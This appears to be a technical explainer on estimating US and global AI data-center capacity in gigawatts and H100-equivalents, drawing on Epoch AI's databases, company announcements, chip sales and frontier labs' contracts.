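Over short periods, most of the growth in the total can be new capacity at sites already in the database. An earlier version of Epoch AI's summary page listed 96 sites and 15.1 GW. The later version lists 99 sites and about 0.6 GW more. Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 MW, and Prometheus rose by at least 200 MW, since it wasn't among the five largest sites in the earlier version. These two campuses, both in the database since its launch, account for at least 0.5 GW of the increase, so the three additional sites can't have contributed much.

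Using each building's opening date solves most of this problem. A forecaster can use the newest version of the database to add up the capacity that was running at the end of each past quarter. A newly found site then raises the totals for past quarters as well as the latest one, as Wood Mackenzie's revisions do for the pipeline.

Growth rates calculated this way are still too high for the early quarters. The database mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, so its total starts close to zero and even a modest addition produces a large percentage increase. The gigawatts added per quarter are more meaningful, though they exclude many sites below 100 MW.

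### Gigawatts that companies report

Company announcements cover the smaller sites that satellite searches miss. Microsoft has been the most regular source. On its July 2026 earnings call, it reported adding "another gigawatt of capacity" in the second quarter (Microsoft, 2026). It had used the same phrase for the first quarter and reported "nearly one gigawatt of total capacity" for the last quarter of 2025.

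In October 2025, Amazon announced that it had added 3.8 GW of power capacity in the previous 12 months, an average of 0.95 GW a quarter. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected at least 1 GW more in the final quarter of 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360. That was a plan, so it shouldn't go into a series of energized capacity until Amazon confirms that it added the capacity.

| | Microsoft | Amazon |
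|---|---|---|
| **October–December 2025** | Nearly 1 GW | At least 1 GW planned |
| **January–March 2026** | About 1 GW | No gigawatt figure found |
| **April–June 2026** | About 1 GW | No gigawatt figure found |
| **July–September 2026** | No gigawatt figure found; 24 new data centers | No gigawatt figure found; an AI chip installed about every 14 seconds |
| **Places** | Worldwide | Not stated, presumably worldwide |
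| **IT or facility power** | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Uses** | All | All cloud uses |

The table leaves out Oracle and CoreWeave, two large providers of rented AI computing, because no comparable quarterly figures were available for them.

Microsoft rounds its quarterly additions too coarsely to show a trend. Additions of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 GW could all be reported as "a gigawatt", even though the amount added per quarter would have grown 44% in two quarters. The company also expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years. If it adds a steady 1 GW a quarter, that implies it started with about 8 GW.

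Total capacity is a poor guide to how fast AI capacity is growing. Doubling total capacity in two years means growth of about 41% a year, but *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reported that Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in the year to June 2026. When that year ended, Microsoft officials gave no new breakdown of the capacity, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

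The missing figure for July to September 2026 can be estimated only roughly. In the second quarter, Microsoft added a gigawatt and opened 31 data centers, an average of about 32 MW each. It opened 24 in the third, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the same average size, those 24 would add about 0.8 GW. Data centers of that size are too small for Epoch AI's database to cover reliably, which is why the two sources complement each other.

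Capital spending can't show how much capacity has been switched on. Microsoft's rose from $41 billion to $45.2 billion between the two quarters, but about three-quarters of the latest amount went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, up from two-thirds. Higher memory prices account for some of the increase. The company is also changing how it accounts for future data-center leases, which will move some of them out of capital spending.

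Amazon's latest information is even harder to convert to power. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, quotes Jassy as saying that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 560,000 chips a quarter, but their power use depends on the type of chip. Amazon's earlier gigawatt figures are better defined, because Jassy said the capacity planned for late 2025 consisted of power, data center and chips. This is close to energized capacity with the equipment installed.

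JLL's count of completed data centers offers a rough check on these announcements. At their recent rates, Microsoft and Amazon together would add nearly 8 GW a year. JLL counted 9 GW completed by all companies in North America in 2025, when Google, Meta, xAI and many landlords were also building there. A good part of Microsoft's and Amazon's capacity is most likely abroad, although JLL may also have missed some sites, so the full 8 GW shouldn't be counted as American.

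Some of the capacity may also appear in another company's figures. *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (The Irish Times, 2026) shows how heavily Microsoft depends on other companies' buildings. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that delays at third-party providers affected Microsoft's cloud business. If Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave, both companies may count it. Stargate Abilene could appear three times, under Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI.

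### Building a quarterly series from both sources

A quarterly series of US AI capacity should measure IT power and count each building once, in the quarter when it starts running. The buildings in Epoch AI's database should form the base, with company figures used only to estimate the capacity that the database misses.

1. Save a dated copy of the database and remove the sites outside the United States.
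2. Make one row for each building, with its location, developer, chip owner, user, IT power and opening date. Assign its capacity only to the chip owner, so that Abilene counts under Oracle and nowhere else.
3. Record the last date on which the building was clearly unfinished and the first on which it was clearly running. If those dates fall in different quarters, test how much the result changes when the building moves from one to the other.
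4. Add up the buildings that opened in each quarter. Omaha contributes 79 MW to the second quarter of 2024, 79 MW to the fourth and 79 MW to the second quarter of 2026.
5. Convert each company's announced gigawatts into US AI capacity in IT power. Subtract the buildings already listed under that company, and any capacity it rents that is listed under another chip owner. What remains is an estimate of its unlisted sites.
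6. Repeat the whole calculation with each new version of the database, and put newly found buildings in the quarter when they opened, not the quarter when Epoch AI found them.

The subtraction in step 5 works better over four quarters than over one. A company may count a building when the power is connected, while Epoch AI may give it a date several months later. In a single quarter, that difference could make the remainder negative or lead to the building being counted twice.

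Suppose Microsoft adds 4 GW of facility power worldwide in a year, at a peak PUE of 1.2. If 60% of that is in the United States and 60% of the US share is for AI, the US AI addition is 1.2 GW of IT power (4 × 0.6 / 1.2 × 0.6). If the database already lists 0.8 GW in Microsoft buildings for that year and another 0.1 GW that Microsoft rents is listed under CoreWeave, the series gains the remaining 0.3 GW from unlisted sites.

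These shares are guesses, and the remainder depends heavily on them. It falls to zero if 50% is in the United States and 50% is for AI. It rises to about 1.3 GW if those shares are 70% and 80% and Microsoft was already reporting IT power. The listed buildings and the estimated remainder should therefore go in separate columns, with a range for the remainder, so that a change in an assumed share isn't mistaken for a change in construction.

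## Converting gigawatts into AI computing capacity

A capacity figure becomes an estimate of AI compute in four steps:

1. Divide facility power by the peak PUE to get IT power. Skip this step if the figure already measures IT power.
2. Multiply by the share of IT power that serves AI.
3. Divide by the IT power each chip needs, which gives the number of chips.
4. Multiply by the number of H100e each chip counts as.

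As a formula:

AI compute = facility power / peak PUE × AI share / IT power per chip × H100e per chip

Suppose a 1 GW site has a peak PUE of 1.2, uses three-quarters of its IT power for AI, and runs on Nvidia's GB200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Each GB200 needs about 2,090 W of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e. The site has 833 MW of IT power, of which 625 MW serves AI, enough for about 299,000 chips, or 757,000 H100e.

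### How much compute fits in a gigawatt

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, but each chip needs about twice that much IT power. The most common H100 server draws 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies this by 1.14 to cover IT equipment outside the AI servers, which gives 1,453 W per chip. One gigawatt of IT power therefore holds about 690,000 H100s.

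The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using Epoch AI's power and performance figures. The last three columns are in millions of H100e.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | 1 GW of IT power | 1 GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 1 GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia A100 (2020)** | 926 W | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| **Nvidia H100 (2022)** | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
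| **Amazon Trainium2 (2024)** | 871 W | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| **Nvidia mix, end of 2025** | – | – | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| **Google's TPUs, v5 and later** | – | – | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| **Nvidia GB200 (2024)** | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.86 |

Even excluding the A100, 1 GW can correspond to anywhere from 0.49 million to 1.21 million H100e. The choice of chip changes the figure by a factor of about 1.8, and whether the gigawatt refers to IT or facility power changes it by another factor of 1.4.

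The Nvidia mix in the table has about 1.5 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) for every Blackwell chip. This mix suits a fleet that a company built up over several years. The GB200 row is a closer match for a building that opened in 2026.

Google's average combines chips with very different computing capacity per gigawatt. Multiplying each chip's rated power by 1.74, Epoch AI's combined server and IT overhead, gives about 0.49 million H100e per gigawatt for the TPU v5p and 1.40 million for the v6e. The overhead comes from a GB200 system, so it may not fit Google's servers. Using the H100's ratio of about 2.1 instead lowers the v6e figure to 1.18 million.

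The factor of 1.14 is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35, so an H100 could need from 1,275 to 1,721 W, and a gigawatt of IT power could support from 581,000 to 784,000 H100s.

Counting chips wrongly can cause a bigger error than any of these assumptions. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell chips, and a full rack contains 72. The 2.53 H100e figure is for a single Blackwell chip. In Epoch AI's experience, a source that mentions 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 single chips, not superchips or racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts each Blackwell chip as two because it is made from two pieces of silicon.

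Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana is a real example of this conversion. Epoch AI once listed it at about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100e. If that was facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 917 MW for IT equipment, enough for about 690,000 H100e of Trainium2. Epoch AI generally calculates a site's compute from its power, so the match isn't independent evidence. Amazon's statements are a better test. The company confirmed nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips at the site by October 2025 and planned a million by year-end. Epoch AI's estimate for late December was 714,000.

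### Why compute grows faster than power

Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a gigawatt that opens this year adds more compute than one that opened three years ago:

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in H100e per watt

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales, as of January 2026, are detailed enough to separate the two factors. The table adds up Nvidia and Google chips. Power is the chips' rated power, before overhead, so the efficiency figures are higher than those for IT power.

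| | Q1 2023 | Q1 2024 | Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute sold** | 117,000 H100e | 693,000 H100e | 1,015,000 H100e |
| **Rated chip power** | 131 MW | 580 MW | 846 MW |
| **H100e per MW** | 891 | 1,195 | 1,200 |

In the year to early 2024, as the H100 was replacing the A100, power grew 4.4-fold and efficiency rose 34%, so compute grew 5.9-fold. Over the next two quarters, compute grew 47% and power 46%. Efficiency barely changed because H100s and H200s still supplied most of the compute sold. Since efficiency rises in steps when a new chip generation arrives, a forecaster who assumes a smooth yearly gain will get individual quarters wrong even if the long-run average is right.

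The average efficiency of all installed chips changes more slowly than that of new chips, because the old ones keep running. If a company has 1 GW of IT power filled with H100s and adds 1 GW filled with GB200s, its power doubles and its compute rises from 0.69 million to 1.90 million H100e, or 2.8-fold. Average efficiency rises by 38%, although the new chips are 76% more efficient than the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025 while its compute grew about 4.5-fold.

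The next gain in efficiency should come from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips but had recognized no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. The capacity of buildings that opened before autumn 2026 should therefore be converted into compute at Blackwell's efficiency or lower.

### How the deployment lag changes the answer

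Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of one quarter for its site database, but in its model of OpenAI's fleet, it lets the lag vary from half a quarter to two quarters.

The lag matters most when one chip generation is replacing another. Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, and nearly 70% of its data-center compute revenue in the next quarter. Blackwell and Hopper chips cost about the same per watt, so Blackwell's share of the power used by the chips sold was roughly the same as its share of revenue.

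Suppose 1 GW of IT power opened in mid-June 2025. With a one-quarter lag, its chips were sold in March, when Blackwell's share was nearly 70%, and the site holds about 1.05 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, they were sold in December, and the estimate falls by 18% to about 0.86 million. Epoch AI finds a similar effect in its OpenAI model, where uncertainty about the lag moves compute per watt from 17% below the central value to 16% above it.

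Once one chip generation dominates sales, the lag between delivery and operation hardly affects the chip mix, but the total delivered still exceeds the total running. If the delivered total grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 27% a quarter, a one-quarter lag makes it about 27% larger than the running total.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e measures chips only by their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI, for example, groups Nvidia's H200 with the H100, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB.

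Memory matters because a chip running a finished model (inference) often waits for data. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (the rate at which they can read and write data) has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than their peak computing speed. The need for bandwidth is also rising. *RPU*, a February 2026 paper that proposes a chip for reasoning models, explains that long outputs and tight response times demand more bandwidth, which leaves computing systems less fully used.

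Estimates of growth depend heavily on the measure used. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), combined chip sales with an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Growth in H100e therefore understates growth in the number of agents the industry can run. H100e is a better fit for training, since Epoch AI understands that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

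Inference more often uses 4-bit numbers. That usually doesn't change the ranking of chips, because peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. But if a chip had unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, H100e would not count the extra speed.

An idle chip also adds as much to the H100e total as a busy one. If an operator raises the average use of its chips from 40% to 50%, it gets 25% more work from them, but neither the gigawatts nor the H100e change. A million chips on one campus have the same H100e as a million of the same chips spread over fifty sites, although a developer would find it much harder to train a single model across the fifty sites.

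### Estimating compute from chip sales

Sales of AI chips offer a second route to the same quantity that doesn't start from buildings. For Nvidia, Epoch AI calculates

chips sold = compute revenue × share from each chip type / average price

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter. It totaled $111.0 billion for the nine months to October 2025. The shares come mostly from comments made on Nvidia's earnings calls, and the prices come from media reports and analysts. For the GB200, Epoch AI uses a price of $33,000 to $42,000.

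Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check Epoch AI's model. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. These errors partly cancel, so the model's total in H100e is only about 7% below the total from Huang's figures.

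Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the finances of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom chips, and Google was by far the largest customer. That puts Google's spending at around $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Its estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000 each, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

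Estimates for Amazon have been the least reliable. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on the size of its data centers and on guesses about what share of the chips those data centers held. A month later, Amazon reported 1.4 million.

These figures estimate chips delivered, not chips in use. They don't subtract retired chips, but this has little effect while sales are growing this fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives most of these estimates a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over time, which blurs sudden changes in the quarterly figures.

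### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world's total AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and that the chips would draw more than 10 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the release to January 8, 2026, and describes the 10 GW as the power the hardware requires. That figure covers only the chips, and Epoch AI notes that a whole data center typically draws about twice as much, so the facilities would need more than 20 GW. Comparing the 10 GW with a data series that measures the power of whole facilities would make AI look about half its real size.

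The 15 million figure is for roughly autumn 2025, because the Nvidia revenue data available at the time ended in October. It also included the Trainium2 overestimate of about 0.7 million H100e. The year-end total was probably well above 15 million, since Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100e by then. If Nvidia's share was between 60% and 70%, the world total was 19 to 22 million H100e.

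Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. A newer analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026), found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

Both numbers can be right, but the lower one is the better guide to the near future. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the total stock ends up growing at the same rate. The 2.6-fold growth in Li's comparison suggests that the stock is already close to that rate. If it grows 2.6-fold from 15 million, it will reach about 39 million H100e in the autumn of 2026, though Epoch AI's confidence intervals allow for a total well above or below that.

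There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may only reflect the wait for Rubin. Google's purchases are evidence against a slowdown. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, 2026) estimates that shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The total compute shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

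### Matching chips with buildings

The chip series is global and measures deliveries, while the building series covers the United States and measures capacity that is switched on. To compare them, a forecaster has to convert one into the other:

US IT power added for AI = H100e delivered one quarter earlier × US share / H100e per GW

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a US share of 72% since 2022, based on customs records, and a Chinese share of about 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an older dataset of large computing clusters, in which the United States has about 75% and China 15%. Epoch AI also says five American hyperscalers held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, but that is a share by ownership rather than location, and some of those companies' chips are abroad.

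Chip smuggling makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 were smuggled in 2024. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year.

The calculation for 2025 goes as follows:

1. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 5 million H100e by the end of September 2024 and 15 million a year later, so manufacturers delivered about 10 million in between.
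2. At 72%, 7.2 million of those went to the United States.
3. With a one-quarter lag, they started running during the calendar year 2025.
4. At about 1 million H100e per gigawatt, a value between Trainium2 and the GB200, they needed 7.2 GW of IT power.

For 2026, the same steps start from about 24 million H100e delivered in the year to the autumn. At 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, they imply that US sites would have to switch on 14 to 16 GW of IT power for AI in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

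If a count of AI buildings comes out well below a chip-based estimate, some chips may be waiting in warehouses for power. They may also be in buildings the tracker hasn't found, or in older data centers that operators have converted. Or the chip estimate may be too high, as it was for Trainium2. If the count comes out higher, operators may have energized some halls before filling them, or filled them with older chips than the forecaster assumed.

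How the gap changes over time helps distinguish these explanations. If slow installation is the cause, the gap should close when the chips start running, although a new one may open while sales keep growing. If the tracker has missed sites, the gap remains until the tracker finds them and revises past quarters. If the US share or efficiency figure is wrong, the gap stays at about the same percentage.

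Scaling up Epoch AI's site database to a global total can't confirm the estimate from chip sales. The scaling uses the database's 46% share of global AI compute, and that share was calculated from the chip sales total, so the result will reproduce the chip estimate.

### How much new US capacity serves AI

No publisher appears to report the AI share of new US capacity, but the chip estimates imply a range. JLL counted 9 GW of completed data centers in North America in 2025. If that is IT power, the 7.2 GW needed for AI is 80% of it. If it is facility power, AI needed 8.6 to 10.1 GW, or 96% to 112% of it. If the share was above 100%, some chips must have gone into existing buildings, or JLL missed some sites.

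The result depends heavily on the deployment lag. With a two-quarter lag, the chips that started running in 2025 were sold when sales were about a fifth lower, so the share falls from 80% to 64%. If those chips also averaged 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, the share falls to 58%. A reasonable range for new capacity is therefore 60% to 95%, with 80% as a central value.

AI's share of existing capacity is much lower. Multiplying the chips' 10 GW by 1.74 for server and IT overhead and by the US share of 72% gives 12.5 GW of IT power. That is 32% of the 39 GW that JLL counted at the end of 2025, or 39% to 45% if JLL measures facility power. Applying the 80% share to all existing capacity would roughly double the estimate of US AI compute.

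The two shares are linked by how fast each part is growing:

AI share of new capacity = AI share of existing capacity × growth of AI capacity / growth of total capacity

We can roughly check the estimate from chip sales against Microsoft's plans. These imply yearly growth of 80% in AI capacity and about 41% in total capacity, so AI's share of new capacity would be about twice its share of existing capacity. If AI made up 32% to 45% of Microsoft's existing capacity, as in the national estimate, it would make up 62% to 88% of the new capacity. That is within the range from chip sales, though it is based on one company's worldwide plans.

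If data centers add 2 GW of IT power in a quarter and the AI share of it is filled with GB200s, the addition is 1.5 million H100e at an AI share of 60% and 2.3 million at 95%. This range applies only to series that cover all data centers. The AI share may also differ between projects that opened in 2025 and those that will open in 2028.

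## Comparing capacity with what frontier labs use and plan

Only part of the world's AI compute goes to frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI models. OpenAI is the only one that has published its own power capacity over several years, reporting 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Quartz (2026) reports that, in an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI put its rival Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

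OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025. Anthropic added about 1.1 GW, assuming it had perhaps 0.3 GW a year earlier, an estimate based on its cloud spending. Together, the two labs had 3.3 GW at the end of the year. Developers added well over 100 GW to Wood Mackenzie's US pipeline that year, or at least 60 GW for each gigawatt the two labs gained. Nearly all of it was for later years or other customers.

### Turning the labs' gigawatts into compute

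Epoch AI starts from OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW and allows for an error of up to 50 MW either way, because OpenAI rounded it. It also estimates a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power instead of IT power. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts.

Repeating the calculation with many different values gives a median of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For the end of 2024, the median is 384,000 and the interval is 276,000 to 485,000.

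OpenAI's power therefore grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 while its compute grew about 4.5-fold. The capacity it added that year held about 1.04 million H100e per gigawatt, compared with 0.64 million in the capacity it already had. Assuming that compute grew only as fast as power would have underestimated year-end compute by 30%.

The growth rate is less certain than the year-end level. Rounding alone means power could have grown anywhere from 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's second method, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices, gives nearly the same result for the end of 2025 (1.64 million H100e) but 506,000 for the end of 2024, so compute would have grown only 3.2-fold.

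The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic needs more caution, because OpenAI was trying to convince investors that it was ahead. Epoch AI allows for 1.0 to 1.9 GW and assumes that about half of that capacity powered Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. Its cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at 74%. Both percentages can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or if its chips were cheaper to rent.

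The table below shows Epoch AI's estimates for five labs, in H100e. The last column divides each estimate by the roughly 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of world total, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
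| **Anthropic** | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| **SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)** | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |
| **All five** | 1.46 million | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least certain, because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, that 69% of this capacity was running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running capacity. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

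### Why a lab can grow faster than the total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google rents out much of its capacity to cloud customers, and Google and Meta run large recommendation systems for content and advertising. Some of the rest goes to smaller language-model developers and to companies working on images, biology and robotics.

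The result depends on how long chips take to start running. If the lag is two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million H100e and OpenAI's share rises from 11% to about 15%. The combined share of the five labs rises less, because a longer lag also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab.

While other users hold most of the compute, a lab can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share:

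share after *t* years = share now × (growth of the lab's compute / growth of world compute)^*t*

In an example Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five. More recent estimates of world growth are lower. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year and the two labs still quadruple their compute, their share reaches 40% in 1.6 years and 80% in 3.2 years, or early 2029 if they started from 20% at the end of 2025.

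After that, the labs can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling, AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A forecaster who projects a lab's recent growth beyond 2028 therefore assumes either an enormous increase in construction or that the lab's share of the total will approach 100%.

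The five labs' combined share already seems to have risen in 2025, from roughly 29% to 38%, as their combined compute grew about 4.2-fold, although the 2024 estimates are rough.

A lab can also gain compute by renting a data center that already exists. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e. That is almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the deal added nothing to US capacity.

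### What the labs have planned and signed

Announcements about future capacity range from goals to buildings under construction. An agreement for "up to" a certain amount sets a maximum, so it is closer to an option than an order. The table lists some of the main announcements as of late 2026.

| Lab or parent company | Capacity | Status | Timing | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 30 GW in total | Goal | By 2030 | Worldwide |
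| **OpenAI** | 10 GW from several suppliers | Signed contracts | Original deadline 2029 | All US |
| **OpenAI** | 10 GW campus | Signed lease | 20 years, announced August 2026 | Ohio |
| **OpenAI** | 3.2 GW campus | Planned site | Announced July 2026 | Georgia |
| **OpenAI** | Stargate New Mexico, 5.1 million H100e | Under construction | End of 2028, in Epoch AI's projection | New Mexico |
| **Anthropic** | Up to 5 GW from Amazon | Signed, with a ceiling | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | Includes a campus in Indiana |
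| **Anthropic** | 5 GW of Google's TPU chips | Signed | From 2027 | Mostly US |
| **Anthropic** | Part of SpaceX's Colossus sites | Signed, but either side can cancel | Through 2029 | Memphis area |
| **Google** | 110,000 chips rented from SpaceX, about 0.2 GW | Signed | From October 2026 | Memphis area |
| **Meta** | Hyperion campus, several gigawatts | Under construction | In phases | Louisiana |
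| **SpaceXAI** | Colossus 2, 1.8 million H100e | Partly running, still expanding | Early 2027, in Epoch AI's forecast | Memphis area |

OpenAI's contracted capacity has grown quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the company had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States by late April. OpenAI contracted 3 GW of that in 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Over the same period, it pulled back from an expansion in Texas and from projects in the UK and Norway, so the sites included in a total can change even when the total rises.

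Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* describes the 30 GW goal as global, so it shouldn't be compared with US capacity. OpenAI's more recent agreements include the Ohio lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), and the Georgia campus (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). The Ohio lease alone is as large as all the contracts OpenAI had announced by April. Many deals are far smaller, such as the six-year contract for 457 MW of AMD chips reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

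Forecast dates differ even for sites under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at the campus by the end of 2028. The campus appears to be Project Jupiter, where Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect any power until 2029.

Anthropic has committed to about 15 GW from more than a dozen suppliers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic gives a date for only a small part of its agreement with Amazon, saying that nearly 1 GW is due by the end of 2026. GIC quotes Anthropic's figure of 5 GW for its agreement with Google and Broadcom. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that this capacity will start coming online in 2027. Anthropic can also buy up to 2 GW of AMD chips (*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*).

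In Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, $213.8 billion of about $895 billion in commitments, or 24%, either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing, or can be terminated (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Nearly all of that 24% is due after September 2027, so the contracts for the next year are much firmer than the later ones.

The SpaceX agreements are an exception. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion for that capacity through 2029. But Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that allows either company to leave on 90 days' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that this right begins in early 2027. If Anthropic left, its compute would fall but US capacity would stay the same, because the chips would still exist.

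Dividing Anthropic's total commitments by the cost of a gigawatt would overstate its near-term capacity. The total has since risen to $900.9 billion, but only about half of it falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Estimating the AI lab's capacity at Google or Meta requires multiplying the company-wide target by the lab's share. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to serve its cloud business in 2026. Some of that runs DeepMind's models for business customers, but much of it serves other companies.

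Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) notes that Meta had begun the multi-gigawatt Louisiana project by September 2025. Meta also signed cloud deals worth about $7–8 billion a year with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, most of which probably hadn't started at scale by the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, these deals would supply roughly 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, about two-thirds of what Meta's lab had at the time.

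SpaceXAI is in the opposite position because its parent, SpaceX, rents out capacity that the lab could otherwise use. In mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million of that after subtracting Anthropic's share, and Google's rental from SpaceX has reduced it further.

### Checking earlier targets

In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners promised to reach a 10 GW target by the end of that year, according to Fortune. OpenAI did not have signed contracts for that much until April 2026, about four months late. Its running capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, and Epoch AI knows of only one operational Stargate campus, at Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power. OpenAI therefore roughly kept its promise if the target meant contracts, but anyone who read the target as running capacity would have overestimated it about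 fivefold.

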